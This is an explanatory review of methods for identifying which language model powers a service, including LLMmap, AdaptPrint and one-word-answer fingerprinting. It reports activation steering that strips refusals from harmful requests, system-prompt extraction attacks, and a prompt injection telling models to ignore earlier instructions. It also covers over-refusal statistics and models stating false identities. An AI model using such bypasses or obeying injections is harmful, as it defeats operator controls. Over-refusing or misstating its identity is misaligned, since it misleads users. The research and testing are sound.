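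Refusals also depended heavily on the required answer format. When the format was open, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the time on offensiveness and Qwen1.5 32B refused 52.0%. Each figure is about three times the model's average across three equally common formats, so the models almost never refused in the two formats that demanded only a label. An operator who requires one-word answers could therefore remove many refusals by accident.

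Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for the connection between persona and refusal inside two small models. Each layer of a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. Zhong and Li averaged these numbers under instructions to be compliant and subtracted the average under opposite instructions. The difference is a "compliant persona" direction, which they added to the numbers while the model processed a request. Adding it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B cut refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the replies were incoherent or otherwise broken. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

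When Zhong and Li removed the persona direction from Llama's layer 20, refusals returned to 96.8%, but they had just added the direction at that layer, so removing it largely undid their own change. Removing it at layer 22, after the added direction had passed through further processing, is a better test. This brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%.

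Zhong and Li also added a direction associated with refusal. At layer 14 this barely helped, but at layer 22 it raised Llama's refusals to 42.8%. They conclude that the signal to refuse still forms in the earlier layers and that the persona blocks it later, before it reaches the output. The experiment changed numbers inside the models and did not test written personas, so it does not show how much an instruction such as "You are Robin" would change refusals. It gives a plausible reason why an instruction about character could change them.

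### Secrecy rules

Operators use secrecy rules to protect the text of the system prompt, the name of the model, or both. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system prompt can contain proprietary instructions and security rules, and that a leak may help an attacker plan the next step.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, measured how well defensive instructions protect a system prompt. They placed known system prompts in four frontier models, tried to recover the text, and scored how close the recovered version was to the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. A simple defence was a general instruction not to reveal the prompt, while a detailed one described known kinds of attack, how to recognise them and how to respond.

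| Model | No secrecy rule | Simple rule | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple rule lowered the average score by only 6%, and Claude's score even rose slightly. The detailed rule lowered the average by 18%, but no model's score fell below 0.5. A score of 0.5 does not mean that half the prompt leaked, because any two system prompts for an assistant share some meaning, and an attacker who learned nothing would still score above zero. Comparing the columns is more informative, and shows that even elaborate instructions gave limited protection. This result concerns the prompt's text, however, and may not apply to a model's name, which is much shorter.

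These scores measure only leakage, so they do not show how many useful answers the rules prevent. A model that must keep a secret without lying has to refuse some harmless questions. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an example from an earlier OpenAI specification in which a system prompt bans the word "delve" and a curious user asks whether the instructions include that word. The recommended reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that," because "yes" would reveal the instruction and "no" would be a lie.

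### Refusal wording as a clue to the model

The refusals that restrictive instructions produce might still help to identify a model, because models differ in how they refuse.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, and had GPT-5.5 label the features of each refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Llama 3.1 8B also usually gave no reason, and both older models often repeated nearly the same sentence. An earlier study, *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), used similar repetition to detect most refusals, by collecting each model's most frequent stock phrases.

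Apologies in refusals can help distinguish even closely related models. Qwen3 32B apologised in 61% of its refusals and Qwen3 8B in 14%, so a refusal with an apology favours the 32B model by about 4 to 1, and one without favours the 8B model by about 2 to 1. An investigator would need several refusals to be confident. The clue would not work for every pair of models, since the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points across the features of wording.

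The differences were stable when Li and colleagues collected a second set of refusals from 13 of the models, with rates changing by an average of 3.4 points. They are less stable between model versions. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. A fingerprint based on refusals would therefore need regular updates. It might also need separate records for different kinds of refusal, since a model may refuse a question about laundry differently from a request for help with a violent crime.

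An operator could try to erase these differences by dictating a standard refusal. Direct evidence is lacking on whether the model's own wording would survive this. Lei and colleagues gave their assistants a fallback reply, but their scores record only whether the model refused. The closest evidence comes from McCauley and colleagues, who tested dictated refusals. GPT-5.4 almost always gave the prescribed refusal, so a standard sentence would probably hide nearly all of its usual wording. DeepSeek V3.1 gave other replies more than half the time, and these could help an investigator identify the model.

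Even if every refusal is worded identically, models may differ in which requests they refuse. An investigator could send on-topic, off-topic and disguised questions and record only whether each one received the standard refusal. Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3 235B would probably produce very different records on the disguised questions. But the record would also depend on the hidden prompt. Mistral's refusals of disguised questions rose by 70 percentage points when its instructions grew from one paragraph to eight, which is more than the gap between Claude and Qwen.

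## Asking a model what it is

The simplest way to find out which model a service runs is to ask the model. Security testers do something similar with computers on a network, called banner grabbing, because many programs send their name and version to anyone who connects. A language model has no such label, so it generates "I was made by OpenAI" like any other reply, from what it learned in training and the text it is given.

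A model's answer about who made it is evidence of what it is, but weak evidence if other models would often give the same answer. Suppose a GPT model answers "OpenAI" 95% of the time when asked who made it, a small open model trained on ChatGPT's replies does so 80% of the time, and a Llama model does so 1% of the time. The answer "OpenAI" then favours the GPT model over the Llama model by 95 to 1, but over the small open model by only about 1.2 to 1. If an operator's system prompt tells all three to answer "Larkfield Mobile" and they always do, every ratio is 1 and the answer doesn't help tell them apart.

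### Why a model may not know its own name

Most of a model's training text predates the model, so it contains little about that model and a great deal about older, better-known ones. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model has no built-in knowledge of what it is. Developers have to teach the model its identity during fine-tuning, and a model that hasn't learned its name may instead give one from the earlier training text.

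Even developers who teach a model its name rarely seem to teach it the exact version. Pasquini and colleagues examined 42 models for LLMmap, and only a few could give their name or origin. Those usually gave only the family, such as Llama or Phi. The one exception was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which gave its full version. In 2025, other researchers asked four open models identity questions, 500 times each, in original and quantised forms. The replies named the family and the developer but not the specific model. When the researchers asked directly about size or quantisation, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded, and the models often refused or made up a figure. An honest answer can therefore support a claim about the model's family, but it can't show that a host is running the original weights rather than a compressed copy.

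A second source of error is training text that contains other models' answers. Developers often train a new model on the replies of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. If some of those replies include "I am ChatGPT", the new model can learn to write that too. Pasquini and colleagues think this explains most of the wrong names they saw. A model can also learn the wrong name without deliberate copying, because published text now includes many chatbot conversations. Users noticed that replies from Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and gave a link to OpenAI's developer site. iFlytek denied having rebranded ChatGPT and blamed widely used training data.

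A correct answer may also come from the system prompt. In July 2025, ChatGPT's system prompt began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) recovered this line by asking GPT-4o to repeat the text above the message. Similar requests to the web versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 produced approximate copies of their prompts, and all three prompts identified the model within the first two lines. API calls may not include those lines, so the same model may identify itself correctly in the app and wrongly elsewhere. For example, users who asked GPT-4 for its version through the API reported that it answered GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

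### How often models give the wrong name

The *Spartacus* study was an early attempt to measure the problem. Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested 27 models with questions such as "Who are you?" and found identity confusion in seven of them (25.93%). They also collected earlier cases from users. In one, a user asked Google's Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, and Bard answered yes. It then denied that Google had developed it, and it gave the same account when the user switched to English.

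Li, Zhuang and colleagues then compared the models' outputs to check whether the models that gave wrong names were copies of others. The outputs differed clearly, so the researchers concluded that the models were distinct and these names were hallucinations. This is good evidence against simple rebranding, but it does not rule out distillation, because a model trained on ChatGPT's replies can learn to call itself "ChatGPT" and still answer most questions differently.

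Pasquini and colleagues listed 14 models that gave a wrong identity. Eight of them named OpenAI or one of its products at least some of the time. Some examples:

| Model | Real developer | Identity the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| Falcon 40B | Technology Innovation Institute | OpenAI |
| Qwen2 7B | Alibaba | DeepMind |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Google | Jasper or GPT-3 |

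These are all small or old models by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones make the same mistake. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with 12 probes, most of which approached the question indirectly. One asked how the label would read in a future museum exhibit about the model. Another was the question "which company built you?" written as a formula in symbolic logic. Each probe opened ten separate conversations, making 120 per model, or 90 for the text-only models, which skipped the three probes that used images. If the model avoided the question, a second language model asked up to three follow-ups, each more direct than the last.

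A third language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted the conversations into four groups: a correct identity, a wrong identity stated directly, a wrong identity in a hedged or fictional form, or no identity. The strict error rate is the share of conversations with a direct wrong claim. The table compares the overall strict error rate with the rates for two of the probes. In the subscription probe, a user of a coding assistant asks which model it is so they can find the right website and manage a subscription.

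| Model | All probes | Subscription question | Logic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | 10% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 30% | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 37% | 100% | 90% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0% |

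Krishna and Jain disguised most of their questions because they expected models to do well when questioned directly. However, the subscription question is barely disguised, and Xiaomi's MiMo and ByteDance's Seed got it wrong in all ten conversations. Neither model made any errors on the museum question. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus did much better on the subscription question than on the logic formula. The same model can therefore look completely reliable or completely unreliable depending on which question it is asked.

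When a model gave the wrong identity, it most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as its developer. Krishna and Jain see this as a possible sign of distillation but say their results can't prove it. The newer Qwen and Kimi models made far fewer errors than their predecessors, perhaps because their developers had trained them more on their own names.

The exact rates are uncertain. Nobody labelled the conversations by hand, and when Krishna and Jain checked a sample, they found that Gemini had inconsistently separated direct wrong claims from hedged ones. A conversation that contained both the right and the wrong name also counted as an error. They used the models through OpenRouter, the marketplace where Parikh found unexplained extra text in some requests. A wrong name there would normally be the model's own error, but it could also come from a hidden prompt or a substituted model.

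Some models identify themselves consistently. While investigating the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick that answered like Gemma 4, Parikh asked two other hosts of Llama 4 Maverick for the model's name and maker, three times each and without a system prompt. Every reply named Llama and Meta. When a model is this consistent, a different answer from another host is a good reason to look more closely. The expected answer is much weaker evidence that the host is honest, because a dishonest host can easily make another model give it.

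### When the operator supplies a false name

An operator can change a model's stated identity with one sentence. Researchers tried this in 2025 on Google's Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B. They gave each model the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", asked it repeatedly who it was, and searched the replies for the names of the real model and developer. The models generally adopted the false identity, and the prompt made the search significantly less accurate for all three.

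Some replies contradicted the prompt, however. In one, the model described itself as trained "by Mistral AI, not Meta AI". A reply like this names a likely developer. It also suggests that the model has received hidden instructions, because the user had not mentioned Meta.

Rare slips can be enough for a patient investigator. If a model gives its real developer in a share p of its replies, and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing at least one slip in n attempts is

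1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model slipped in 2% of its replies, an invented rate, one question would probably reveal nothing, but 100 questions would produce at least one slip 87% of the time. The investigator would then have to decide which replies to believe, because a model with Qwen3.5-Plus's habits might contradict its system prompt and still name the wrong company. The method also works less well on models that follow their system prompts more strictly, and the models in this experiment were from 2024.

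### How a wrong answer can still identify a model

Searching a model's replies for its name fails when the model gives a false one. A behavioural classifier can still work, because it relies on differences between models' replies, and a false reply can be as distinctive as a correct one. For instance, Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly answered Phi. If an investigator already suspects a Phi-3 model, the answer "GPT-4" is a strong sign of the mini version.

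A model's evasive or invented answers can also help identify it. Pasquini and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models declined to give information that might compromise their "internal architecture or development process", a reply the researchers saw from no other model. Models often invented answers to questions such as "What's the size of your training set?", but the invented answers differed from one model version to another.

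A wrong name is less useful for identifying a model when many models share it. Both OpenChat models in LLMmap's list and a model from Nous Research called themselves ChatGPT, so that answer alone could not distinguish them. Wrong names can also disappear with an update. A classifier trained to recognise Qwen3.5-Plus by its wrong names would have much less evidence to use on Qwen3.6-Plus.

All these clues depend on the system prompt leaving the model's own answer unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues found that "Who created you?" was the most effective question of this type, partly because system prompts affected it less than "What's your name?". This is probably because operators often name an assistant without mentioning who trained the model. Robin's instructions, for example, include a name and an employer but no developer. Robin may still refuse to answer because the question isn't about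 phone plans.

Adding a prompt injection, in this case a command to ignore the earlier instructions and answer accurately, raised LLMmap's accuracy by 4%. The injection helped most with questions about identity and made little difference to harmful requests, which models already refused in much the same way under any system prompt.

If the operator dictates the whole answer, an investigator learns little from it about which model is behind the service. For example, if the system prompt requires "I was created by Larkfield Mobile", Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium give the same reply when they comply. The investigator then needs to ask questions that the operator did not anticipate.

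### What developers allow

A developer may also limit what an operator can make its model claim. Suppose a user asks Robin, "Are you Claude?" Robin could answer, "I'm Robin, Larkfield Mobile's assistant," decline to discuss which model it runs on, or answer, "No, I'm not Claude." If Robin does run on Claude, the last answer is a lie, while the other two only withhold that fact.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows an operator to give Claude a different name and personality. It also allows Claude to decline to reveal which AI model a product is built on. But Claude should not actively deny being Claude or imply that the product uses a different model, so an operator can't properly tell it to say that Meta made it.

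A separate rule covers whether Claude may deny being an AI. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes the instruction to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", which applies even when Claude is playing another AI character. Robin can follow this rule and still keep its model secret by answering "Yes, I'm an AI."

In OpenAI's "delve" example, a model refuses to answer rather than lie. The same reasoning would allow a model to withhold its developer's name rather than give a false one. However, the example concerned the wording of a system prompt, so it does not establish a rule about product personas or the name of the underlying model.

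Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may not follow them. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and say the company keeps adjusting its systems to bring them closer to it. They introduced a set of tests to measure how well models follow the Spec. The false-name experiment doesn't show whether either company's models follow its rules, because it used models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba. *STEMMA* doesn't show this either, because its system prompts gave the models no false identity to maintain.

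An investigator relying on Anthropic's rule would need to know how often Claude breaks it under pressure. Suppose an operator orders the model to deny being Claude, and other models answer "No, I'm not Claude" 90% of the time. A denial then favours another model by 45 to 1 if Claude gives that answer 2% of the time, but by only 1.8 to 1 if Claude gives it half the time. A refusal to answer is harder to interpret, because Anthropic allows Claude to refuse and an operator can tell any other model to do the same.

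## Classifiers that name the model, tested under unfamiliar system prompts

A trained classifier can detect habits that an operator didn't think to mention in the system prompt. Its developers collect replies from known models, label each with the model that wrote it, and adjust the classifier until it predicts the labels well. But the classifier may rely on details that come from the system prompt rather than the model. If every example of Robin in the training data ran on a Llama model, the classifier could score well by treating the words "Larkfield Mobile" as a sign of Llama. It would then misidentify the model when the telephone company moved Robin to Qwen.

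The best check is to test the classifier on replies written under system prompts that did not appear in its training data. Holding back a random share of the replies for testing is weaker, because replies written under the same prompt can end up in both the training and test data. Only some of the best-known accuracy figures come from the stricter test.

### How LLMmap works

Pasquini and colleagues looked for probes that meet two requirements. Let d measure how different two replies are. For a probe q, the average of

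d(model v's reply to q, model v′'s reply to q)

over pairs of different models should be large, and the average of

d(model v's reply under s, model v's reply under s′)

over pairs of configurations should be small. A configuration, s or s′, consists of the system prompt, the sampling settings and any framework that rewrites the user's message. "What is two plus two?" meets the second requirement but not the first, since nearly every model says four. "What's your name?" often fails the second.

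The researchers collected about 50 candidate questions, some written by hand and some by ChatGPT. The candidates included questions about the model's maker and training data, harmful requests, questions such as "Is climate change real?" that models tend to answer predictably, and sentences that mixed several languages. A simple search then picked eight that worked well together. A question that is weak alone can still be picked, because it may separate two models that the other questions can't.

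Once the service has answered all eight questions, an embedding program turns each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. LLMmap joins each question's list to its reply's list and compresses the result to 384 numbers. The eight compressed lists then go into a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, which compares the eight exchanges. A final layer gives each of the 42 known models a score, and LLMmap picks the model with the highest score. The trainable part has about eight million adjustable numbers and takes up 30 megabytes, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

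To train it, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 3,150 applications, 75 for each of 42 models. Each application combined a model with a randomly chosen system prompt, temperature and penalty for repeating words. About a fifth also used a framework that either pasted four to six retrieved passages into the prompt or told the model to reason step by step.

The researchers had 60 system prompts, some from online sources and some generated automatically. They used half for training and half for testing, and split the sampling settings and framework templates the same way, so no test application shared a system prompt or template with a training application.

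Under these new prompts, LLMmap named the right model 95.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for guessing. With only the first three questions, it was right about 90% of the time, and accuracy levelled off after eight. LLMmap identified 41 of the 42 models at least 90% of the time. The exception was Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, which it often confused with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B.

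### Recognising models added after training

The version that chooses among 42 known models needs retraining whenever a new model comes out. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built an open-set version that produces a signature of 384 numbers instead of a name. They trained it on pairs of applications to produce similar signatures when both run on the same model under different prompts, and different signatures when they run on different models. To identify the model behind a service, it finds the signature in a database that is closest to the service's own. Adding a model to the database requires only a new signature.

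This version reached 91% on models it had seen in training. To test it on new ones, the researchers trained it on 41 models, added the signature of the 42nd to the database, and checked whether it recognised that model under unfamiliar prompts. They repeated this for every model. The average was 81.2%, ranging from 72% for Qwen2 72B to 88% for Llama 2 7B. For anyone using the tool today, 81% is more relevant than 95%, because most models now in use are newer than its training data.

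Even the 81% figure applies only when the right model is already in the database. A separate classifier decides whether a service's model is missing from the database, and it was right a little over 82% of the time.

LLMmap did much worse at tracing modified models back to their source. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested it on 22 models that developers had made from other models by instruction tuning, specialised training or quantisation. LLMmap's released open-set network ranked up to 19 possible parents for each model, and put the right one first in five cases and in the top three in 11. Guessing would put the right parent first in about one case.

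Zeng and colleagues did not vary the system prompt, so this result is only weak evidence about its effect. It does show that naming a version and recognising a descendant are different skills. LLMmap learned to separate the signatures of different versions, even when one was derived from the other. Many of the candidate parents were also base models, which are not trained for conversation, while LLMmap learned mainly from models that are. An auditor who wants to know whether a product descends from a particular model should therefore not rely on LLMmap's 95% accuracy.

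Zeng and colleagues' own method ranked the right parent model first in all 22 cases, but it needs the probabilities a model gives to four answer options for each of 13,594 inputs, and an ordinary chatbot shows only its replies.

### New prompts of a different kind

LLMmap's test prompts were new to it, but they came from the same collection as its training prompts. *AdaptPrint* uses a harder test with 18 system prompts. Ten came from public collections of instructions for services such as coding help, event planning and shopping, and were generally much longer than the rest. Six came from LLMmap's own collection, and the researchers wrote the other two. The longest prompt was about 21 times as long as the shortest. Twelve models ran under every prompt, making 216 cases, and each method had to identify the model from 27 candidates.

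LLMmap identified the right model in 36.6% of these cases, using stored signatures from candidates running under one general system prompt. In a second test, the researchers used signatures from all the other system prompts and cut the list of candidates to 12, and LLMmap's accuracy rose to 57.4%. The shorter list alone would have helped, but AdaptPrint's accuracy rose by only six points with it, compared with 21 for LLMmap in the second test, so much of LLMmap's gain probably came from the more varied signatures. An investigator would therefore do well to record each model under several system prompts.

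The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LLMmap, since it comes from the developers of a competing method and nearly all the candidates were models outside LLMmap's original 42. Some drop from 95% was therefore likely even without harder prompts. But the fall to 37% is large enough to show that the original result does not hold for every kind of service.

AdaptPrint tries to avoid the problem by starting from the service's own replies. First, another language model writes a question on the service's subject, which should have a fairly definite answer that can be worded in different ways. A request for a romantic poem is too open, because even one model would give different replies each time. A simple factual question is too narrow, because all models would give nearly the same reply. For Robin, a suitable question might be which of two phone plans is better for someone who travels twice a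 year and rarely makes calls.

AdaptPrint then compares the service with the candidates in three ways, with every candidate running under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

- **Direct.** The candidates answer the same question.
- **Continuation.** The candidates receive the first part of the service's reply and continue it. AdaptPrint compares their text with what the service actually wrote next. It does this from three starting points and keeps the two best scores.
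- **Follow-up.** The service and the candidates all see the first question and the service's reply, then answer a second question about it.

The last two comparisons reduce the effect of the hidden prompt, because the candidates work from text that the hidden prompt has already shaped. If Robin writes in short, formal sentences, a candidate that continues one of its replies will probably do the same without seeing Robin's instructions. In a small trial with four models, each generally gave a higher probability to its own replies than to those of the other three, which supports the idea that a model can continue its own text more faithfully than another model.

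The score for each comparison is half similarity of meaning and half overlap of wording. The overlap, known as Jaccard similarity, is

J = word sequences found in both replies / distinct word sequences found in either reply

If the service's reply contains 40 distinct sequences, a candidate's contains 60, and they share 20, J is 20/80, or 0.25. If the candidate's reply contains 120 sequences but still shares only 20, J falls to 20/140, or 0.14. This penalty for length made Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, which tends to write long replies, hard to recognise. AdaptPrint recognised it under fewer than ten of the 18 prompts. A measure that ignored the extra text raised that to 13, but applying it to every model lowered overall accuracy to 32.4%.

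With the normal score and three opening questions, AdaptPrint named the right model in 80.6% of cases. Each opening question leads to one follow-up, so this took six messages to the service. With a single opening question, it was right in between 56% and 66% of cases. Combining the three comparisons also helped, since none exceeded 68% alone. Under each of the 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint was right for at least eight of the 12 models.

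Questions on the service's own subject are also less likely to be refused. The researchers used an automatic filter to judge whether each method's questions suited each of the 18 services. It rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 combinations of question and service, but only three of AdaptPrint's 54. A service with such a filter, or a model that kept strictly to its scope, would refuse most of LLMmap's questions, but Robin would presumably still discuss the two phone plans.

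AdaptPrint may also be better at tracing fine-tuned models to their parent models, though the evidence is limited. It ranked the correct parent first in eight of 12 tests, but these covered only two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each at six sampling settings.

### Recognising a model from ordinary text

Classifiers may be able to identify a model without specially chosen questions. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 replies to everyday requests from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model from a single reply 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

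To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the replies and trained new classifiers on the altered text.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reply | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only (headings, lists, bold and so on) | 73.1% |
| Reply paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
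| Reply translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Reply summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify most replies. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the other models. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased or translated the replies, so exact wording is not the only clue. The models also differ in what they include and how much detail they give. The first token of a reply was enough for about 50% accuracy.

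These habits show up across many kinds of request. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on four small open models' replies to one collection of prompts and tested them on three others, where accuracy was between 88% and 99%. Sampling settings also had little detectable effect on the replies. A classifier trained to tell which of two sampling methods had produced a Llama model's replies was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

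System prompts could be a bigger problem, because many of them include instructions that affect these features. Requiring plain text removes the formatting, and requiring brevity removes much of the extra detail. Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of instruction on the four small models. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they had to use plain text.

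Those small losses are encouraging, but the researchers put the instructions in the user's message and gave every model the same ones. They also appear to have trained the classifier on replies written under the same instruction. Identifying the model behind Robin would be harder, because an investigator would not know Robin's instructions and would be using a classifier trained on ordinary replies.

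The method is weaker on closely related models. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Training on another model's replies also makes models harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at distinguishing their replies fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

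A classifier can confidently misidentify a model that was left out of its training. When the researchers trained a classifier without Grok and then tested it on Grok's replies, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. A buyer who used such a classifier to check a service running on Grok could easily conclude that it ran on GPT-4o.

### Conversations under 40 system prompts

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran six models under 40 different system prompts. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Llama 3.1 8B and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. A small Qwen model talked with each of them on 70 topics, such as booking a flight or persuading a friend to go hiking, producing 240,000 conversations.

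Their simple classifier counts words and short runs of letters, measures habits such as punctuation and message length, and learns how much weight to give each feature. From a few turns of conversation, it named the right model 98% of the time. It could even tell GPT-OSS 20B from GPT-OSS 120B with 95% accuracy.

It is unclear how well this would work under a new prompt. White and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the conversations into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Their description does not mention keeping whole prompts out of training. If they split the conversations at random, nearly every test conversation used a prompt that also appeared in the training data, and the 98% result shows only that one classifier can handle 40 known prompts.

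The 40 prompts were also fairly similar to one another. Half were original descriptions, each a few sentences long, of an assistant's manner, such as cheerful, concise, diplomatic or Socratic. The rest were paraphrased or shortened versions of five of these. None limited the assistant to a particular subject, gave it tools or told it to keep a secret.

A second experiment did use unseen prompts, but for a different task. The classifier had to decide whether two conversations came from the same model under the same system prompt. White and colleagues trained it on 15 of the original prompts and tested it on the other five. In the main test, the two conversations always came from the same model, so only the prompt could differ.

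With one pair of conversations, the AUC was 0.77. Combining the evidence from five conversations per assistant raised it to 0.83, and fifty raised it to 0.94. Any two conversations differ in many accidental ways, and these differences tend to cancel out over fifty. The method also worked on models that were not in its training data, with an AUC of 0.75 from one pair.

These figures measure how recognisable the prompt is, not how well anyone could name the model. A recognisable prompt makes the model harder to name, because two assistants can sound consistently different and still run on the same model. White and colleagues' results also suggest that summarising a prompt matters more than paraphrasing it. A classifier trained on both versions could tell a prompt from a two-sentence summary of it with nearly 99% accuracy, but its accuracy was less than 80% for a paraphrase. Guessing would give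 50%.

The prompt's effect became harder to detect as conversations went on. When White and colleagues cut 24-turn conversations into short pieces, pieces from the first six turns gave an AUC of 0.87 and later ones gave 0.77. This fits Mu and colleagues' finding that models follow their instructions less after many unrelated exchanges. Later turns might therefore show more of the model's own habits, which would help an investigator identify the model. But they might instead contain less information of any kind, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

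### One-word answers under a system prompt

Parikh's method identifies a model from its answers to questions such as "Name a smell". It has no trained weights and scores each answer by how often the candidate model gave it before, adding 0.1 to the count so that an unseen answer scores a little above zero.

This scoring can help the method identify the right model even when a system prompt changes some of its answers. In an invented example with 20 possible answers, the true model's eight stored answers are "petrichor" six times and "lavender" twice, and a rival's are "lavender" all eight times. A new answer of "petrichor" favours the true model by 61 to 1. A new answer of "lavender" scores 0.21 for the true model and 0.81 for the rival, so it favours the rival by only about 4 to 1. One "petrichor" therefore slightly outweighs three "lavenders". Even if a persona makes the model give common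 answers most of the time, a few unusual ones can still be enough to identify it.

Parikh's comparison of scoring methods shows how much these unusual answers matter. On the 66 questions for which every model had a full set of eight answers, this scoring identified the right model from forty answers 92% of the time. Counting only how often the answers matched each model's most common answer gave 76%, because it ignored the less common ones. Measuring the distance between the two sets of answers, as Bruckner does for verification, gave 65%, because one answer to each of forty questions is too little data to estimate that distance well.

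In tests with no system prompt, across all 96 questions and 94 models, accuracy rose from 54.5% with ten answers to 78.2% with 20, 92.5% with 40 and 98.4% with 96.

To test the effect of a system prompt, Parikh asked 14 of the models 31 of the questions under three conditions: no system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." and "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." The stored answers all came from models without a system prompt, and all 94 models remained candidates.

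| Questions and repeats | No system prompt | "Helpful assistant" | "Ava" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, asked twice | 66% | 60% | 56% |
| 20 questions, asked twice | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 31 questions, asked twice | 98% | 89% | 86% |
| 31 questions, asked four times | 100% | 94% | 91% |

The generic prompt lowered accuracy by six to nine percentage points, and the persona lowered it by nine to 16. Collecting more answers made up for much of this loss. With all 31 questions asked four times, the method named the right model 94% of the time under the generic prompt and 91% under the persona. But the test included only 14 models, so consistently misidentifying one would lower accuracy by seven points, and the errors in the last row may come from just one or two models.

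Surprisingly, even "You are a helpful assistant." made a difference, though it has nothing to do with smells, birds or desserts. Many developers use that sentence or something like it by default. Collecting the stored answers under a few common prompts might reduce the loss, as more varied references seem to have done for LLMmap, but Parikh did not test this.

Both prompts also left the models free to answer the questions. Repeating the questions would not help against a scope limit like Robin's. A longer persona with interests and a backstory might change far more of the answers.

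### How the tests compare

The highest accuracies come from the studies with the fewest models or the most familiar conditions.

| Study | System prompts in the test | New to the classifier? | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 30, with varied sampling and frameworks | Yes | 42 | 95.3% |
| *AdaptPrint* | 18, including ten from real services | Yes | 27 | 80.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Not tested | 5 | 97.1% |
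| White and colleagues | 40 short descriptions of manner | Probably not | 6 | 98% |
| Parikh | Two single sentences | Yes | 94 | 91–94% |

The percentages do not rank the classifiers, because the tests differed. Sun and colleagues' classifier made its decision from one reply, while Parikh's needed 124 answers to reach the figures in the table. The tests also used different sets of models. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is easier than choosing between two versions of Llama 3 70B, and a list of 94 models contains many that are as closely related as those two versions.

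AdaptPrint used the most realistic prompts and reported the lowest accuracy, even though its method was designed to handle them. For a new service with a long, specialised prompt, 80% is therefore a better guide to accuracy than 95%.

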